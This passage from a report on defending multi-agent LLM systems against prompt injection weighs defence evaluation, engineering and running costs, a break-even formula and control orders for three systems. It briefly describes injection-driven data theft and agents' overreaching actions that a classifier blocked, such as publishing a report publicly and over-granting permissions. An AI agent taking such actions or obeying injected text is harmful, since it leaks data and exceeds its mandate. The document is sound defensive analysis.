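A company can count the actions its defences blocked, but the count may include harmless ones. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would contain a false alarm if each session sent about 26 harmless calls to the classifier and the errors were independent. Someone has to examine the blocked calls to find out how many were dangerous.

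Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an upload failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. In another, an agent tried to shut down many running jobs. In the third, an agent tried to give an account far more power than the user had requested. These are believable examples of useful blocks, but Anthropic picked them and none involved an injection, so they don't show how well auto mode handles attackers.

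All these records omit attacks that nobody noticed. If the company doesn't log outgoing email, a theft like the one in the job-applicant example leaves no incident to count. A company with poor logging can therefore report fewer attacks than one that investigates carefully. Similarly, the value of a vendor's claim that it knows of no successful attacks depends on how well the vendor can detect them.

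Vendors also have little reason to release tests in which their safeguards performed badly, and outsiders usually can't repeat a vendor's tests because the attacks and traffic are private. The Trajectory Labs and Apollo tests are better than purely internal ones, but Anthropic arranged both and reported the results itself.

None of these studies or vendor reports compares defences under controlled conditions in a live multi-agent deployment. Paul and Nandy, Peters-Gill and colleagues, and the ORBIT researchers all used test systems. The 1,053-person study was controlled, but it covered only one permission request in a prepared coding environment.

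A company could run its own small comparison by randomly assigning ordinary requests to two versions of its defences and planting harmless test records that ask the agents to email a code to an address the company owns. The number of codes that arrived would give an attack success rate under real working conditions, including for attacks that the detectors missed. Because the company would have designed the attacks itself, the result wouldn't show how often real attackers try or how skilled they are.

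## Estimating engineering cost and choosing controls

A company pays for a defence in five ways:

- building it, which includes listing tools and writing rules as well as programming
- running it, in extra time, tokens and storage
- lost utility, meaning the ordinary tasks that the agents no longer complete
- false alarms, which take up staff time and delay harmless work
- maintenance, because models, tools and data formats keep changing

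Research covers these costs unevenly. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), most papers on protecting agents' memory report an attack success rate, but only a few report any figure for utility.

### What it takes to build a control

Neither Paul and Nandy nor Peters-Gill and colleagues give staff hours for their defences, and there seems to be no published figure for the staff that a defended multi-agent system needs. The nearest evidence on building time comes from tools for single coding agents.

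*ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system, for example that an agent must run the tests before it commits code. An agent using GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies into such rules in 34 minutes, at $0.028 each. The paper estimates from engineers' pay that writing one by hand costs about $11, so the whole set would cost about $6,700 by hand and $17 by machine. The machine figure excludes the work of finding and fixing bad rules, which someone still has to do. In a separate test, rules written by another model blocked 18 of 76 harmless runs, 17 of them because a rule was too broad. The harmless runs were deliberately close to forbidden behaviour, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary work. The system also missed 23% of violations, which fell to 5% after the model revised the rules once.

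*PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that refining a policy took about 15 minutes and ten added lines. The policy is a plain-English description of confidential data, which a model uses to screen prompts. The model flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. Rules for a policy gate need more precision, so they will probably take longer than 15 minutes.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) measures engineering work by the number of items produced, not hours. Its policies cover 24 points where an agent's action takes effect, such as writing a file or calling an outside service. They classify 149 fields and have 141 tests, or about six of each per point. The first review found 18 faults, half of them serious. At the same ratio, the three tools in the job-applicant system would need about 19 classified fields and 18 tests, and the first draft would contain two or three faults.

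The time needed to defend a system depends on how many of its tools have outside effects, how many of its data sources outsiders can change, and how many handoffs its agents make. Exceptions also take time, because someone has to decide who may receive what. Installing the software is often easier than this work. Of the 41 defences Wang and colleagues reviewed, 22 attach to an agent from outside, while 8 require a new prompt structure and 4 require a different model.

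*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that rules written by end users usually end up as text in a prompt, which the model may not follow, whereas rules enforced by code need a programmer or administrator. For example, a recruiter can say who should see applicants' details, but a developer has to write the code that enforces this.

### What it costs to run

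Rules in ordinary code add little running time. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time of a recorded agent session. Using a model to judge each risky action takes longer and costs more. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks a coding agent's operations this way. Its 7.8 judgements per task added $0.0036 (38%) to the cost of a task and raised the average time from 60 to 108 seconds. AgentSentinel, an earlier defence in the same test, made 63.7 model calls and more than quadrupled both time and cost.

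Replaying parts of a task to check whether outside text caused an action also takes much more time and many more tokens. *AgentSentry* (2026) uses this method, and on harmless tasks it took 2.2 times as long and used 2.5 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

Sources disagree about how many extra tokens are needed to separate data from instructions. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) describes the token overhead of defences that redesign the system as minimal. But in tests for *Indirect Prompt Injections*, CaMeL with GPT-4o needed about 2.8 times the input tokens of an undefended agent. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found that CaMeL used 3.3 times as many total tokens, averaged over 15 open-weight models, most of them small. These models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, and CaMeL then made more calls to repair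 them. A company should therefore measure the overhead with the model it plans to use.

Tokens per task can also mislead, because a failed task uses tokens without producing anything. The fourth column below divides the tokens per task by the share of tasks completed under attack:

| Defence | Tokens per task | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per completed task | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
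| None | 28,000 | 50.2% | 56,000 | 16.7% |
| DRIFT | 28,100 | 34.9% | 81,000 | 1.5% |
| Progent | 63,400 | 40.6% | 156,000 | 4.9% |
| CaMeL | 93,700 | 27.2% | 344,000 | 0.1% |
| CapLite | 17,100 | 29.0% | 59,000 | 0% |

Xu and colleagues' CapLite decides, before the agent reads any tool result, which actions will change or send something. Code then allows each action only if its recipient, amount or other target appears in the user's request. CapLite uses 39% fewer tokens per attempted task than an undefended agent but slightly more per completed task, because it completes so few. Stronger models would probably complete more tasks with each of these defences.

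### Why latency understates the cost

Paul and Nandy's six-agent workflow sends 15 messages. Signing adds 3 milliseconds to each message and sanitising adds 12, so together they add 15 × (3 + 12) = 225 milliseconds. That is 4.7% of a 4.8-second run, and no user would notice the delay.

The sanitiser's 2.3% false positive rate matters far more than the added latency. Paul and Nandy don't specify whether this rate applies to each message. If it does, and errors are independent, the sanitiser would flag 29% of harmless runs, the same share as in the earlier alert calculation. If every flag stopped the run and a person took two minutes to release it, staff would spend an average of 0.29 × 120 = 35 seconds per harmless run, more than 150 times the added latency.

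The true figure could be higher or lower. Paul and Nandy describe a sanitiser that checks messages both when they leave one agent and when they enter the next. With 30 independent checks, the sanitiser would interrupt half of all harmless runs. But false alarms often cluster in a few unusual documents, which would reduce the share of runs interrupted. The company could also have the sanitiser delete the flagged passage and let the run continue, although the agent might then lack information it needed.

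*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a higher false positive rate, 5.7% of harmless retrievals, for a full set of defences. At that rate, 44% of tasks with ten independent harmless retrievals would have at least one false alarm, though some of these alarms would lead only to an extra check.

A defence can reduce an agent's running time by making it less able to complete tasks. In tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash for *AttriGuard* (2026), a classifier called PI Detector cut the average running time under attack from 11.5 to 8.6 seconds, but it also cut benign utility from 57.6% to 32.6%. Two other classifiers, PromptGuard and PIGuard, reduced benign utility to 40.2% and 34.8%. *The Price of Safety* cites a similar, older result in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's benign utility on AgentDojo from 69.0% to 41.5%.

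### Comparing the controls

In the next table, "measured" marks a figure from an experiment or count. "Reported" marks a statement whose source doesn't describe a measurement, and "estimated" marks a judgement based on the work involved.

| Control | Building | Running | Lost utility and false alarms | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped tools | List each role's tools and issue separate credentials (estimated) | No added time (reported) | Few lost tasks while roles stay the same (estimated) | Update when a role or tool changes (estimated) |
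| Sanitisers | Define a type for every field and install an extractor for every file format (estimated) | 12 ms per message for a small classifier (reported) | 17 to 25 points of benign utility lost with three classifiers (measured); 2.3% false positives (reported) | Retest with each new data source (estimated) |
| Policy gates | About six fields and six tests per action point (measured) | Minimal time for fixed rules; 79% more time for a model judge (measured) | 1% of harmless calls interrupted in the LivePI study (measured) | Review the rules when a tool changes (estimated) |
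| Data–instruction separation | Write return schemas for every tool and a new interface for each sub-agent (reported) | About 2.8 times the input tokens with CaMeL (measured) | About 14 points of benign utility lost on two strong models (measured) | Keep the schemas and interpreter up to date (estimated) |
| Telemetry | Add trace identifiers, policy decisions and provenance (estimated) | 677 bytes for a compact evidence record (measured); much more for full text (estimated) | No lost tasks if it only records; staff time for false alerts (both estimated) | Collect 30 days of normal activity (reported) and keep someone on call (estimated) |

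Scoped tools have a low burden in every column, so nearly every company should start with them. Sanitisers vary too much to summarise in one row. For example, checking that a value is a date takes almost no compute and causes few false alarms.

Storing telemetry costs far less than paying the people who answer the alerts. If each message needed a 677-byte record, a company whose agents exchange 150,000 messages a day would store about 100 megabytes a day.

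### A break-even formula

A control pays for itself when the attacks it prevents would have cost more than the control does. The break-even point is a loss per successful attack, L:

L = (u × v + c) / (f × r)

Here u is the share of ordinary tasks lost, v is the value of a task, c is the running cost per task, f is the attack frequency in attacks per task, and r is the reduction in attack success. The numerator is the control's cost per task, and the denominator is the number of successful attacks it prevents per task.

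Suppose a control loses 14% of tasks, each worth $1, and costs nothing to run. One task in 10,000 contains an attack, and the control cuts attack success by 30 percentage points. The control breaks even if each successful attack causes a loss of 0.14 / (0.0001 × 0.30), or about $4,700. If the control cuts attack success by only 1.5 points, the break-even loss rises to about $93,000.

These inputs resemble the multi-CaMeL results, but they come from different models. The two strongest models lost about 14% of tasks on AssetOpsBench, while the 30-point reduction is roughly the average for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MultiAgentDojo. The $4,700 therefore combines the small utility loss of strong models with the large security gain of weaker ones. Taking both figures for each model from MultiAgentDojo gives much higher break-even losses:

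| Model | Ordinary tasks lost | Reduction in attack success | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 points | 36.1 points | $14,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5 points | 24.6 points | $20,100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.5 points | 1.5 points | $110,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 points | 0 points | None |

No attack on undefended GPT-5.5 succeeded in this test, so the results don't justify the control, however large the loss from a successful attack would be. The 95% interval for the success rate extends to 0.4%, which would put the break-even loss at about $515,000. Adaptive attackers would succeed more often than the test's fixed attacks did, which would lower the break-even loss for all four models if the defence still held.

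The company also has to recover the cost of building the control. If B is the cost of building and maintaining it, and N is the number of tasks it will protect, the formula becomes:

L = (u × v + c + B/N) / (f × r)

If B is a hypothetical $20,000 and the other values are the same as in the first example, the break-even loss is about $11,300 when the control protects 100,000 tasks and $138,000 when it protects 5,000. Systems that handle few tasks therefore need controls that are cheap to build.

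c should include the cost of false alarms. If a sanitiser interrupts 29% of runs and each interruption takes two minutes of staff time at $1 a minute, c is $0.58 per task. That is about four times the 14 cents of lost utility in the first example, and adding it raises the break-even loss from $4,700 to $24,000. The company should count an interrupted task as either lost or delayed, not both.

*CivicShield* (2026) includes a similar calculation for government chatbots. A service with 100,000 queries a month would spend $1,100 to $5,500 a month on the defence, which would pay for itself by preventing one $10,000 incident every two to nine months. The calculation compares only running costs with incident costs. If the defence also spoiled 1% of queries worth $1 each, it would add $1,000 a month and almost double the lower estimate.

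### Which inputs are uncertain

Attack frequency (f) is the least certain input. The web studies counted injections on public pages, and no comparable count exists for private emails and databases. If f is between one in 1,000 and one in a million, the break-even loss in the first example is between $470 and $470,000. But f is the same for every control against a given attack, so a company can still rank controls by (u × v + c) / r without knowing f.

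How much a control reduces attack success depends on the controls already in place. If scoped tools already stop most attacks, a gate's added benefit comes only from stopping those that remain. If attackers can keep trying, f should count attackers instead of attempts, and r should measure the change in each attacker's chance of ever succeeding.

A lost task may cost less than its value if an employee can quickly do it by hand, or more if the agents return a wrong answer that looks right. The loss per attack is also hard to estimate, because a few severe incidents can account for most of the average. Help Net Security cites IBM's 2025 finding that organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI use paid $670,000 more per data breach on average. That figure compares groups of organisations, so it can't be used to estimate the loss from one injection.

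### Three systems under the same formula

The next table applies the formula to three systems. All the task values and losses are invented, and f is one in 10,000 in all three. The gate's running cost is based on nine interruptions per 123 tasks, as in the LivePI study, at $2 each. The third system's costs include one $2 approval per task.

| System and control | Task value | Utility lost | Running cost | Break-even loss, r = 0.30 | Break-even loss, r = 0.015 | Assumed loss per attack |
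|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant, data–instruction separation | $1 | 0.14 | $0 | $4,700 | $93,000 | $100 |
| Message workflow, policy gate | $5 | 0.01 | $0.15 | $6,700 | $133,000 | $100,000 |
| Payments or production code, separation and approval | $20 | 0.14 | $2 | $160,000 | $3.2 million | $1 million |

### A read-only research assistant

This system searches the public web and writes reports. An injection can mislead the reader, but the agents have no private data to steal and no tool that changes anything. A sensible order is:

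1. Give the agents only search and page-reading tools, and keep private files out of their reach.
2. Remove hidden text from pages, and block images from outside addresses in the finished report.
3. Record which page each claim came from, so that readers can check it.

Data–instruction separation isn't worth its cost here. The assumed loss is far below the break-even loss, and research agents often need to follow up on what they have just read, which a fixed plan handles badly. Scoped tools are much easier to justify. If they caused one task in 1,000 to fail and prevented the same share of attacks as separation, the break-even loss would be about $33.

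The company should instead add a policy gate first if it gives the assistant private documents, because a request for a web page can leak data in its address. The same applies if another program acts on the reports without a person reading them.

### An internal workflow that sends messages

For a system like the job-applicant example, a sensible order is:

1. Scope each agent's tools and data, and remove outside email if employees only need Slack.
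2. Start keeping event records, because detection rules need a month of normal traffic.
3. Add a default-deny gate that checks every recipient against the employee's request.
4. Fix the handoff to the notification agent. If employees always ask for the same kind of summary, ordinary code can post it on Slack without putting it in another agent's instructions.
5. Validate the typed fields in each record and remove outside links from the summary.

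The fourth step prevents boundary laundering and avoids the task failures seen with multi-CaMeL, because a developer writes the plan once instead of a model writing it for each request. The step stops working if employees start making open-ended requests, such as asking the agents to do whatever an email says. The company would then need to compare multi-CaMeL with human approval on its own tasks.

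A model that resists most attacks would also change the choice. The gate would then achieve a reduction of only 1.5 points, so its break-even loss would be $133,000, above the assumed $100,000. Most of the gate's cost comes from reviews. Blocking forbidden calls without reviews would lower the break-even loss to about $33,000, assuming the gate prevented the same attacks and lost no more tasks. The company should therefore keep the gate and cut back the reviews.

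### Agents that move money or change production code

A single wrong action can be very expensive here, and attackers have more reason to try. A sensible order is:

1. Give each agent separate credentials, with spending limits or access to only one code repository.
2. Add a default-deny gate that checks the exact payee and amount, or the exact files and destination, and record every decision where the agents can't alter it.
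3. Require a person's approval for actions that nobody can reverse.
4. Separate data from instructions wherever an agent that reads outside text passes work to one that can act.
5. Have testers attack the system adaptively before launch and after every change of model.
6. Add classifiers and anomaly detection once the company has staff to answer the alerts.

This order follows the AWS and SANS guidance on default-deny and human approval. With a strong model, the break-even loss for separation and approval together is $3.2 million, more than the assumed $1 million. If attacks were ten times as frequent, the break-even loss would fall to $320,000 and the controls would pay for themselves. A company that can't survive the worst case should spend more than the formula gives, because an average loss doesn't reflect the risk of going out of business.

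This order would change mainly if people can undo the actions. If every code change already goes through human review and automated tests before release, that review can replace the approval step, and separation may add too little to justify the engineering effort. Similarly, if a bank transfer waits a day before leaving the account, staff have time to cancel it.

Payments also need a different design if the payee's details appear only on an invoice, as with the electricity bill that ROPE refused to pay. The company could keep a list of approved suppliers and their account numbers, let the agents pay only those accounts, and have a person confirm every change to the list.
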